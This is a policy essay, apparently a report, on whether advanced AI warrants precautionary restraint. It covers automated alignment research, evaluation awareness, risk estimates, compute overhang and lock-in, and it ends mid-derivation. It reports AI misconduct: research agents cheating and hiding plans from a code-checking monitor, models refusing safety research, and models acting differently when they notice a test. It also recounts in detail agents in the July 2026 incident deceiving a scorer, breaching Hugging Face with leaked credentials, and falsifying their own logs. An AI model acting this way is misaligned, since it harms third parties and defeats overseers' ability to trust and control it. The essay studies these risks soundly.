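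The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI model that checked their code. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this result holds up, researchers may not need the next model in order to work on aligning it. But the two models were almost equally capable by Epoch AI's index (156 and 158), so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker model could align a much stronger one.

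### Can models tell which research is worth doing?

Chen and colleagues gave the agents a numerical score to raise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether a model can recognise a good research proposal, which is harder to score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety experiments, and experienced researchers rated them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a rater felt strongly confident and the ratings differed by at least two points. The model being tested had to pick the higher-rated proposal in each pair.

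The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that human researchers would manage 77%, which they calculated by checking how often ratings from other researchers favoured the same proposal. Guessing would give 50% on average, but a guesser's score on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five percentage points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.05

A score of 60% is therefore only about two standard errors above chance, so even the best result could be mostly luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general agent tests. The sample is too small to rank the models, but the results show no sign that this kind of judgment improves as models get better at other things.

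The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that either side could form a considered opinion, since the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web.

The two studies are compatible, because human judgment matters much more when an experiment takes months or when nobody knows how to score the result. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when a person's idea gave them their initial direction, but those agents learned within an hour or so whether an idea worked, so a bad idea wasted almost no time.

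*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in those cases, the AI's research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next model when they hadn't. If researchers found no solution, they would at least know to stop.

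Models can also refuse to help with safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research.

### Would a better model speed up safety work?

People still do much of the work that limits the pace of research. At OpenAI in September, according to Fortune (2026), agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the tasks they successfully completed in four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers gave to agents. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

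When people have to do part of a job, speeding up the rest has limited effect:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (people's share + AI's share ÷ AI's speed-up)

Suppose AI can do 80% of safety research and 95% of research into making models more capable. These numbers are invented, but Chen and colleagues expect AI to be able to do more of the capability research, because that research gets feedback more easily.

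| | AI does its share 10 times faster | AI does its share 20 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | 3.6 times faster overall | 4.2 times faster overall |
| **Capability research** | 6.9 times faster overall | 10.3 times faster overall |

In this example, a better model speeds up safety research by 17% and capability research by 49%. Withholding the model from everyone would slow safety research but also keep it from falling further behind capability research. The result would reverse if AI could do a larger share of the safety work than of the capability work. Giving the model only to safety researchers would be better still, if anyone could enforce that restriction.

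### How would an overhang work?

In the same 2023 essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company thought it safest for artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If it came early, there would be less unused computing power to fuel a sudden jump in its abilities, and people would have more time to learn from experience and adapt.

Suppose the number of chips available for a training run doubles each year, and better methods also double what each chip can achieve each year. The effective computing power behind the best model then grows fourfold a year. The table shows how much effective computing power developers could use under a two-year pause in training, with today's level as 1.

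| | After 1 year | When the pause ends after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | 4 | 16 |
| **Training stops, chips and methods keep improving** | 1 | 16 |
| **Training stops, only chips or only methods improve** | 1 | 4 |
| **Training, chips and methods all stop** | 1 | 1 |

The general formula is:

jump when the pause ends = (yearly growth in chips × yearly growth in efficiency)^(years of pause)

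In the worst case, developers go from level 1 to level 16 in one step. They get no further than they would have without a pause, but nobody gets to study a model at level 4. In return, researchers have two more years with the level 1 model. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how well they can use that model to predict the behaviour of the level 16 model.

The size of the jump depends on how many chips companies keep buying while they can't use them for larger training runs. Many would keep buying, because they need chips to run existing models for customers and could switch those chips to training later. But some demand comes from training itself, so a long pause would probably slow purchases. Someone who worries about overhang therefore has a reason to limit chips as well as training.

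It also depends on methods improving at the usual rate. A ban on large training runs would slow that improvement to the extent that developers need such runs to find out what works. But if the ban allowed other research, AI agents could keep looking for better methods. In Lifland's modelling, delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

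The last assumption is that developers can use everything they have accumulated as soon as the pause ends. A government could instead let them double their computing power every six months, which would spread a sixteenfold jump over two years. This limit works only while it is in force. If the pause collapsed because one country broke it, developers would have a strong incentive to use all their chips at once.

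Building very capable AI early doesn't guarantee slow progress either. If a company builds it while using only a small part of the computing power it could afford, it can buy or rent much more as soon as it sees what the AI can do. Altman's essay also doesn't support a general case against restraint, because he thought the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important.

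### When models notice the test

Stronger models can show researchers new kinds of misbehaviour, but they are also getting harder to study, partly because they increasingly notice when someone is testing them. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on the model's choices by examining its internal activity during behavioural audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that a judge connected Mythos 5.2's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.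 cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The answer matters because a test that a model recognises may tell researchers very little. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes their test. If a misaligned model would fail nine times in ten, a pass lowers their estimate to about 2%:

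(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02

But if the misaligned model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so that it fails only one time in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 18%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

A failure can also be hard to interpret, as when a model attacks a target that it has described as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when it attacked real people.

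Researchers often supervise AI agents by having another model read the agents' actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

These findings weaken the case for getting stronger models as soon as possible to study them. If each generation is harder to test than the last, researchers learn less from each one unless their methods improve in the meantime. To develop those methods, they need models that sometimes notice when they are being tested, and current models already notice very often.

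### Access, time and the kind of restraint

Delaying a model's release mainly affects researchers outside the company that built it, who can't look for failures in the model or use it as a research assistant. The company can avoid most of this problem by giving them early access, as Anthropic did for the people who maintain important software.

A limit on large training runs would hardly affect research like that of Chen and colleagues. Their roughly 1,600 methods each took half an hour of training on one chip, or about 800 chip-hours in total, far less than a frontier model requires. But a rule against using AI agents for AI research would stop such research completely. Legislators could exempt safety research, but they would have trouble defining it, because training that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful.

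The worst arrangement for safety researchers is a pause that stops large training runs while chips and methods keep improving. They would get no new models to study during the pause and might then face a sixteenfold jump. They would gain much more from a pause that also stopped capability research and the growth of computing power, as long as they could keep using today's models. But they would still have to wait until the pause ended to discover the failures that only stronger models have.

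Pacing would let researchers see those failures sooner and in smaller steps. If a new generation of models arrived every year instead of every four months, they would have three times as long to study each one before the next replaced it. The extra time would help most with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, since researchers may need many long runs to observe one reliably. Faster models can't shorten those runs much, and people would still have to decide which runs were worth doing.

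## Does advanced AI qualify for the catastrophe exception?

Almost any policy that slows AI down has drawbacks. One common reason for accepting them is that AI systems far more capable than people might escape human control and kill everyone or take power permanently. If that danger falls under the catastrophe exception, even critics of precaution such as Sunstein should accept strong measures against it.

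Gardiner's and Sunstein's versions of the exception share most of their conditions. The harm has to be extremely severe and irreversible, its probability can't be estimated reliably, the threat has to be realistic, and caution must not require giving up too much. It makes little sense to apply these conditions to AI in general, because most AI failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair loan decision, are neither catastrophic nor permanent. The serious candidates for the exception are future systems that could outdo people at most tasks, and today's frontier models insofar as they lead to such systems.

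### Severity and irreversibility

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be severe enough. The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to the entire death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic recurring every hour for months. A lesser disaster would also count. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, uses "catastrophic" for anything that could kill at least tens of millions of people, which an engineered disease might do. Critics such as Thierer reply that AI's failures will mostly be mundane. That may be true, but it concerns the likelihood of the worst outcome rather than its severity.

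*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that an AI catastrophe would be irreversible. It distinguishes between controlling an AI system and aligning it with human interests. People can correct a misaligned system as long as they control it, and an aligned system still behaves well if they lose control. But if both control and alignment fail, nobody can undo the mistake, so humanity may have only one chance to get this right.

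Present models don't fit that description. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of its research models after the model attacked another company in July 2026. A developer can't do this to copies of a model that outsiders have downloaded or stolen, but people can usually repair the damage those copies do. An AI catastrophe becomes irreversible only when a system can resist every attempt to stop it, and nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to do that.

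Druzin and colleagues add that AI is hard to contain because it is code, which would make a mistake harder to reverse. As Andreessen argued, the difficulty of containing AI also makes regulation harder to enforce.

### What do the probability estimates show?

Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Many people have nevertheless made estimates, most elaborately in a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 169 people spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

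| | Lowest quarter of estimates, up to | Median | Highest quarter of estimates, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| **Superforecasters** | Almost 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and few people changed their minds.

Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher estimates. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

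The answers varied with the wording of the question. The median was 5% when the question was whether "future AI advances" would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 10% when it was whether "human inability to control" advanced AI would do so. The second danger is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but a group with a firm grasp of the probabilities would not have given these answers.

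Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers believed AI "could" trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents weren't asked for a probability, so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could have agreed.

All of these people answered before AI agents had attacked any company, so their estimates may be out of date, though newer ones would not necessarily be better. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) finds little empirical evidence to base such estimates on and recommends that policymakers use tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

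### Can such numbers justify a policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has ever happened. Another is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a large one should occur. No such theory exists for AI. The remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's track record, which is no help with very rare events.

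To show why, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other does too, but never gives a number below 1%, so she would turn a one-in-a-million risk into a one-in-a-hundred risk. If the events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two agree 99% of the time, and on the rest their scores barely differ. For a common scoring method, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly:

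forecasts needed ≈ 1 ÷ (lowest number she gives)⁴ = 1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million

So a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record. This doesn't show that any forecasters do, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect some do, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In their view, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

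Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate a massive share of existing law, since governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He also argues that history offers some guide to AI, because we can split the danger into steps, use precedents to estimate the probability of each, and multiply the estimates. For example, AI already beats people at chess and many standardised tests, and existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

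Multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't produce a precise number, though. Suppose a cautious analyst puts the chance of vastly superhuman AI at 50% to 95%, the chance that it is misaligned at 5% to 50%, and the chance that it then causes extinction at 1% to 40%. These ranges are invented, but they are not unusually wide. Together they put the chance of extinction between 0.025% and 19%, so the highest estimate is 760 times the lowest. Tokson's method is better at showing that each step is conceivable than at showing how likely the whole sequence is.

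Tokson also says that a majority of experts put the risk at 10% or more. In the AI Impacts survey, only a slim majority did, and only for one wording of the question. His argument doesn't depend on this figure, because he recommends maximin, which is for cases in which the probabilities are unreliable. If the 10% were reliable, a government could simply maximise expected value.

Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, have a similar problem. If they are right that nobody can estimate the probability, AI meets one of the conditions for the exception. Their argument therefore weakens a cost-benefit case for restricting AI but strengthens the case for using maximin. They also write that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction, and one reader of the essay asked how they could know that if the risk can't be estimated. They have a partial answer, which is that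 whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom should bear the burden of proof, but that is a political principle and doesn't make their forecast more reliable.

Phillips-Robins denies that a policymaker ever lacks probabilities, because any policy she chooses, including doing nothing, amounts to a bet on how likely the danger is. He thinks she should make the bet explicit and try to improve it. This is sensible advice, but Sunstein's answer to Friedman applies here too, since people can bet without good grounds. For AI, the grounds are poor enough that this condition is largely met. It would not be met if a regulator could confidently say that every plausible probability of the danger was tiny.

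### Outcomes nobody can list

Maximin requires a list of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can write such a list for frontier AI. A regulator who approves a new drug may not know how likely it is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how serious it can be. Many of the harms AI might do are ones nobody has thought of yet.

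They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based only on the past leave out everything except the first group. In the simplest insurance model:

expected yearly loss = expected number of disasters a year × average loss per disaster

If AI has never caused a catastrophe, a simple historical estimate of the first term is zero, and so is the answer.

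Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy borrowed from American terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Under the proposal, teams would write equally detailed stories about AI catastrophes, separate teams of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and the process would repeat. The stories could calm fears as well as raise them, since underwriters would assign very low probabilities to the implausible ones.

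Underwriters trying to price the risk of an AI takeover would have as little evidence as other forecasters. Their method looks more useful for a power grid failure or a disease outbreak, where they can start from comparable losses.

An incomplete list does not entirely rule out maximin. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can get, so an unforeseen route to it would not change the worst case. But the lists of benefits and of ways restraint might go wrong are also incomplete, so someone using Sunstein's version can't be sure how much they would give up by being cautious.

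### The attack on Hugging Face

Gardiner requires a threat to be realistic, so the mere possibility of an unlisted danger can't justify precautions. The best evidence about whether such a danger is realistic comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices, and this account follows METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

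OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The designers of the exercises estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw, though they hadn't intended this. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and on 8 July one of them began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents joined, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

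Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They could have submitted the flags and passed, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had got them, so they tried to deceive it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would show them how the scoring worked. The next day they found a way in by uploading a malicious dataset, and one agent ran its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for some hours, over 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the others. *Brief independent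 investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong post of the findings, describes one agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program. Activity fell on 12 July, when many of the runs ended for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the following day.

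This is strong evidence that misaligned behaviour is a real problem. The agents had clear instructions about which flaw to use, knew they were exceeding those instructions, and harmed a company that had no part in the test. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The message board also let the agents do things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done.

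The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction risk. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators found no sign that they were seeking power or trying to hurt anyone. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also had to rely on other AI agents to read most of the transcripts, which ran to millions of tokens each. The reading agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that their reports were misleading.

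Extinction would also require, at a minimum, that agents pursue something that conflicts with human survival and overcome everyone who tries to stop them. The incident makes it easier to believe that agents would cross a line to reach a goal, but these agents depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but that it would describe current technology, not the future technology that people fear.

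Phillips-Robins argues that a threshold for how plausible a threat must be requires probabilities, because people might accept a 0.01% chance of a reactor accident but not a 0.001% chance that a laboratory leaks a new disease. If regulators have those probabilities, he says, they may as well do a cost-benefit analysis. Resnik's test of plausibility doesn't require them. Serious harm from misaligned agents clearly passes his test because it now has a precedent. Extinction is harder to classify because only the early steps toward it now have precedents.

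### Is the fear of AI a Pascal's mugging?

Narayanan and Kapoor share Broughel's worry that a tiny chance of extinction could justify any expense. They trace the problem to the idea that extinction is almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives.

Phillips-Robins, who favours doing more about such risks, takes the problem seriously. If one policy will certainly save one life and another has a 99.999% chance of saving a million, the second is clearly better. We can then keep lowering the chance slightly while greatly raising the number of lives. Each step looks like an improvement, but eventually the policy almost certainly saves nobody, and it is hard to say which step was the mistake.

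He proposes trusting a claim less as it becomes more extravagant. Unlike a claim that a policy will save ten lives, a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the calculation. Under some assumptions, the expected value of a policy then falls as the promised benefit rises. He also wants policymakers to give a plausible argument in words whenever their numbers depend on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

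The charge of Pascal's mugging is that the probability is tiny and that no evidence supports it. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, or about one in 260, which is not tiny, since most people would not board a plane with that chance of crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the true figure might be one in a million, and nobody can prove them wrong. The critics had a stronger case on evidence before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which is evidence that AI agents misbehave on a large scale. Broughel wrote that if the concern survives a demand for evidence, there may be legitimate reasons to spend significant resources on it. But he also requires evidence that a proposed restriction would stop the misbehavior, and the attack doesn't provide that.

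### How much would caution give up?

Gardiner's strict version of the exception applies only if people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. A permanent ban on advanced AI can't meet that condition. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health, safety and more. Someone with an incurable disease, for example, cares a great deal about a technology that might cure it.

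Arbel and colleagues reply that many of AI's benefits come with harms, such as economic growth that puts people out of work. This is true of some benefits but not of a new cancer drug. They also say that avoiding extinction can be worth the loss of enormous gains, because human life is already very valuable and people would keep inventing things without superhuman AI. They add that governments could relax the rules if an asteroid or a terrible pandemic threatened, but concede that a critic may say it would then be too late to develop the AI.

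Their most useful replies are that regulation is not a ban and that later generations can always speed up. A temporary restraint only postpones the gains. People who die during the delay still miss cures that arrive afterwards, but the loss is far smaller than if the gains never came.

Break-even analysis shows how much the length of the delay matters:

required cut in the risk = cost of the restraint ÷ value of what it protects

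The table uses Posner's deliberately low figure of $600 trillion for human extinction and an invented figure of $5 trillion for the benefits, including lives, lost in each year of delay. It leaves out any new catastrophe that restraint might cause.

| Restraint | Cost | Required cut in the risk | Share of a 3% risk | Share of a 0.38% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half speed for six months** | $1.25 trillion | 0.21 percentage points | 7% | 55% |
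| **Pause of one year** | $5 trillion | 0.83 percentage points | 28% | More than all of it |
| **Ban of 20 years** | $100 trillion | 16.7 percentage points | More than all of it | More than all of it |

A one-year pause is worthwhile if the AI experts' median estimate is right and the pause removes at least 28% of the danger, but if the superforecasters' median is right, it can't be worthwhile even if it removes all of the danger. Someone who values humanity's future a thousand times more than Posner did would find even the ban worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, but she would also be more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

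Short restraints on AI don't sacrifice too much, but they are hard to justify with maximin. Phillips-Robins observes that no policy against pandemics removes the worst case, so a regulator who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Similarly, extinction would remain possible after a one-year pause on AI, so the worst case is the same with or without the pause. A permanent, perfectly enforced ban would remove the worst case of misaligned AI, but it would sacrifice far too much.

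A supporter of temporary restraint therefore has to claim that it makes the catastrophe less likely, but she doesn't need to know how likely the catastrophe is. A driver who slows down in fog has good reason to think she has made a crash less likely, even if she can't say how likely it was. Whether a pause on AI also reduces the risk depends on what people do during it.

### How critics and supporters apply the exception to AI

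Sunstein warns against losing the gains from AI, but he supports strong protective measures if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and adds that if people end up taking too many precautions, "so be it". These positions are compatible if the measures stop well short of eliminating every bad outcome, because he asks only that caution not bring extreme losses.

The main disagreement is therefore about whether it is prudent to wait. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thinks there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now to reduce existential risk. Critics like him would postpone such rules until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by quoting Vanuatu's ambassador at the 1991 climate negotiations, who said of waiting for proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

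The attack on Hugging Face supports both sides. Researchers learned a lot from a containable failure, which is how Wildavsky thought a society should learn. But one of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Waiting is prudent only while failures stay small enough to recover from, and this year's small failure doesn't guarantee that next year's will be. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones the Lucretius problem.

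Thierer and Broughel set stricter conditions. A 3% risk of extinction would probably meet neither Broughel's requirement that the harm be fairly likely nor the strict reading of Thierer's list.

Druzin and colleagues favor much more precaution than Sunstein does. They argue that international law already obliges governments to act against the danger from AI, and that developers should not be allowed to sell an AI system until its possible harmful effects are fully understood. They concede that this shift in the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support. Their proposal is also open to the self-defeat objection, because nobody fully understands the effects of keeping such a system off the market either. Arbel and colleagues avoid this objection by asking only whether there should be more regulation than the very little they saw when they wrote.

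Advanced AI has a good claim to Sunstein's version of the exception, as long as the restraint is limited and waiting is imprudent. It doesn't qualify under Gardiner's strict version if the precaution is a long ban, and it probably doesn't qualify under Thierer's or Broughel's.

| Condition | Verdict for advanced AI | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Met, since the worst outcome is extinction | Good reasons to think that even an uncontrolled AI could not kill or permanently overpower most people |
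| **Irreversibility** | Met if people lose control of a misaligned system, but not by present models | Reliable ways to stop an escaped system, or a present model that survives attempts to shut it down |
| **No reliable probabilities** | Largely met | A tested theory of how training gives AI systems their aims, or proof that the whole plausible range is tiny |
| **Realistic threat** | Met for serious misaligned behaviour, disputed for extinction | Tests of whether agents like those in July would do far worse, or several stronger generations that don't misbehave |
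| **Modest losses from caution** | Not met by a long ban, arguably met by short or partial restraint | Better estimates of the lives and income that each month of delay costs |
| **Waiting is imprudent** (Sunstein) | Disputed | A failure that people struggle to reverse, or a long run of failures that stay small as models improve |

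## What should be done when both choices risk catastrophe?

In the case made so far for treating advanced AI as an exception, the harms of restraint have been lost money, lost time and delayed cures. Many people who want the United States to build powerful AI first fear that if it slows down, an authoritarian government may overtake it and use the AI to rule permanently. Researchers use the term "lock-in" for a political or technological order that nobody can undo. If restraint could lead to lock-in, it could itself cause an extreme loss, which Sunstein's version of the exception doesn't allow.

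### How people might lose control of AI

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei takes both dangers seriously. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear around 2027 and work ten times as fast as everyone else. They stand for the copies of a single AI model running in a data centre. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to.

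Some people argue that such a system would inevitably make that choice, because power helps with almost any goal and an AI trained on many different goals would therefore learn to seek it. Amodei replies that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that real models have a mixture of humanlike motives rather than one goal they pursue single-mindedly. He worries instead that because training is more like growing a system than building one, models develop strange behaviours, some of which could be both persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might conclude that it is playing a video game and that winning means eliminating all the other players.

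An AI could harm people without being hostile to them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) repeat the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison to people who build a hydroelectric dam and flood an anthill without wishing the ants any harm. They also doubt that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, because it could copy itself to other computers or persuade someone to leave it on.

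### How a dictatorship might become permanent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the opposite danger in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a country with a lead of a year or two could defeat any other. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and over the whole war the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

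A dictator with such a lead could also make his rule at home permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel. Amodei similarly argues that today's autocrats depend on people who sometimes refuse orders. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to this kind of rule, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.

"The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines how long totalitarian regimes last. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while starving millions of people. The worst repression ended because their successors, Khrushchev and Deng, weren't willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

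Caplan thinks these successors softened mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from seeing this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but then it stagnates and may become too weak to defend itself. A totalitarian world government wouldn't have this problem, since there would be no freer countries for its leaders to see and no rival countries to defend against.

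Caplan gives surveillance less weight than Aschenbrenner does. He says better surveillance probably wouldn't make a regime last longer, because the real threat came from secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worries more about inventions that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose doubters or treatments that keep a dictator alive. AI could have the same effect if it replaced the officials who might lose faith, or kept pursuing a ruler's aims after his death.

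Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate rose to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and dropped to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all. He admitted that these numbers were guesses. In a post for Econlib (2008), he added that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be helping to bring about totalitarianism. So a world authority strong enough to enforce a ban on AI might make lasting totalitarianism more likely, even if no rival ever took the lead.

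### What does maximin recommend?

Suppose each option carries only one of the two feared risks. Going ahead keeps rivals from winning but may lead to extinction through misaligned American AI. Restraint removes that danger but may let a rival win. Maximin then recommends the option that avoids the worse of these two outcomes.

| Assumption | Worst outcome of going ahead | Worst outcome of restraint | Maximin favours |
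|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction is worse than lock-in** | Extinction | Lock-in | Restraint |
| **They are equally bad** | Extinction | Lock-in | Neither |
| **Lock-in is worse** | Extinction | Lock-in | Going ahead |
| **Extinction is worse, and the rival's AI may also be misaligned** | Extinction | Extinction | Neither |

Most people would probably say extinction is worse, though Caplan suggests an eternity of totalitarianism might be. But the bottom row is the most realistic, because Chinese developers don't know how to align a superintelligence either, and an AI that escaped from them could kill Americans too. A similar problem affects anyone who thinks lock-in is worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States. Going ahead could therefore also end in a rival's permanent rule, so maximin again gives no reason to prefer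 either choice.

A fixed limit on one of the dangers doesn't help either. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. They prefer a limit close to the one the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. That limit is sensible when people can safely postpone the test. But if postponing it may lead to another catastrophe, someone who applies only this limit will accept any increase in the other danger to meet it.

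### A break-even test

People therefore have to compare how much restraint changes each danger. Let m₀ be the probability of losing control of AI if a country goes ahead, and m₁ the probability under restraint. Let k₀ and k₁ be the corresponding probabilities that a rival achieves lock-in. M is the loss if people lose control, K is the loss from lock-in, and C stands for the other costs of restraint, such as delayed cures. Then:

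expected loss from going ahead = m₀M + k₀K

expected loss from restraint = m₁M + k₁K + C

Restraint is better when its expected loss is smaller. Rearranging the terms gives:

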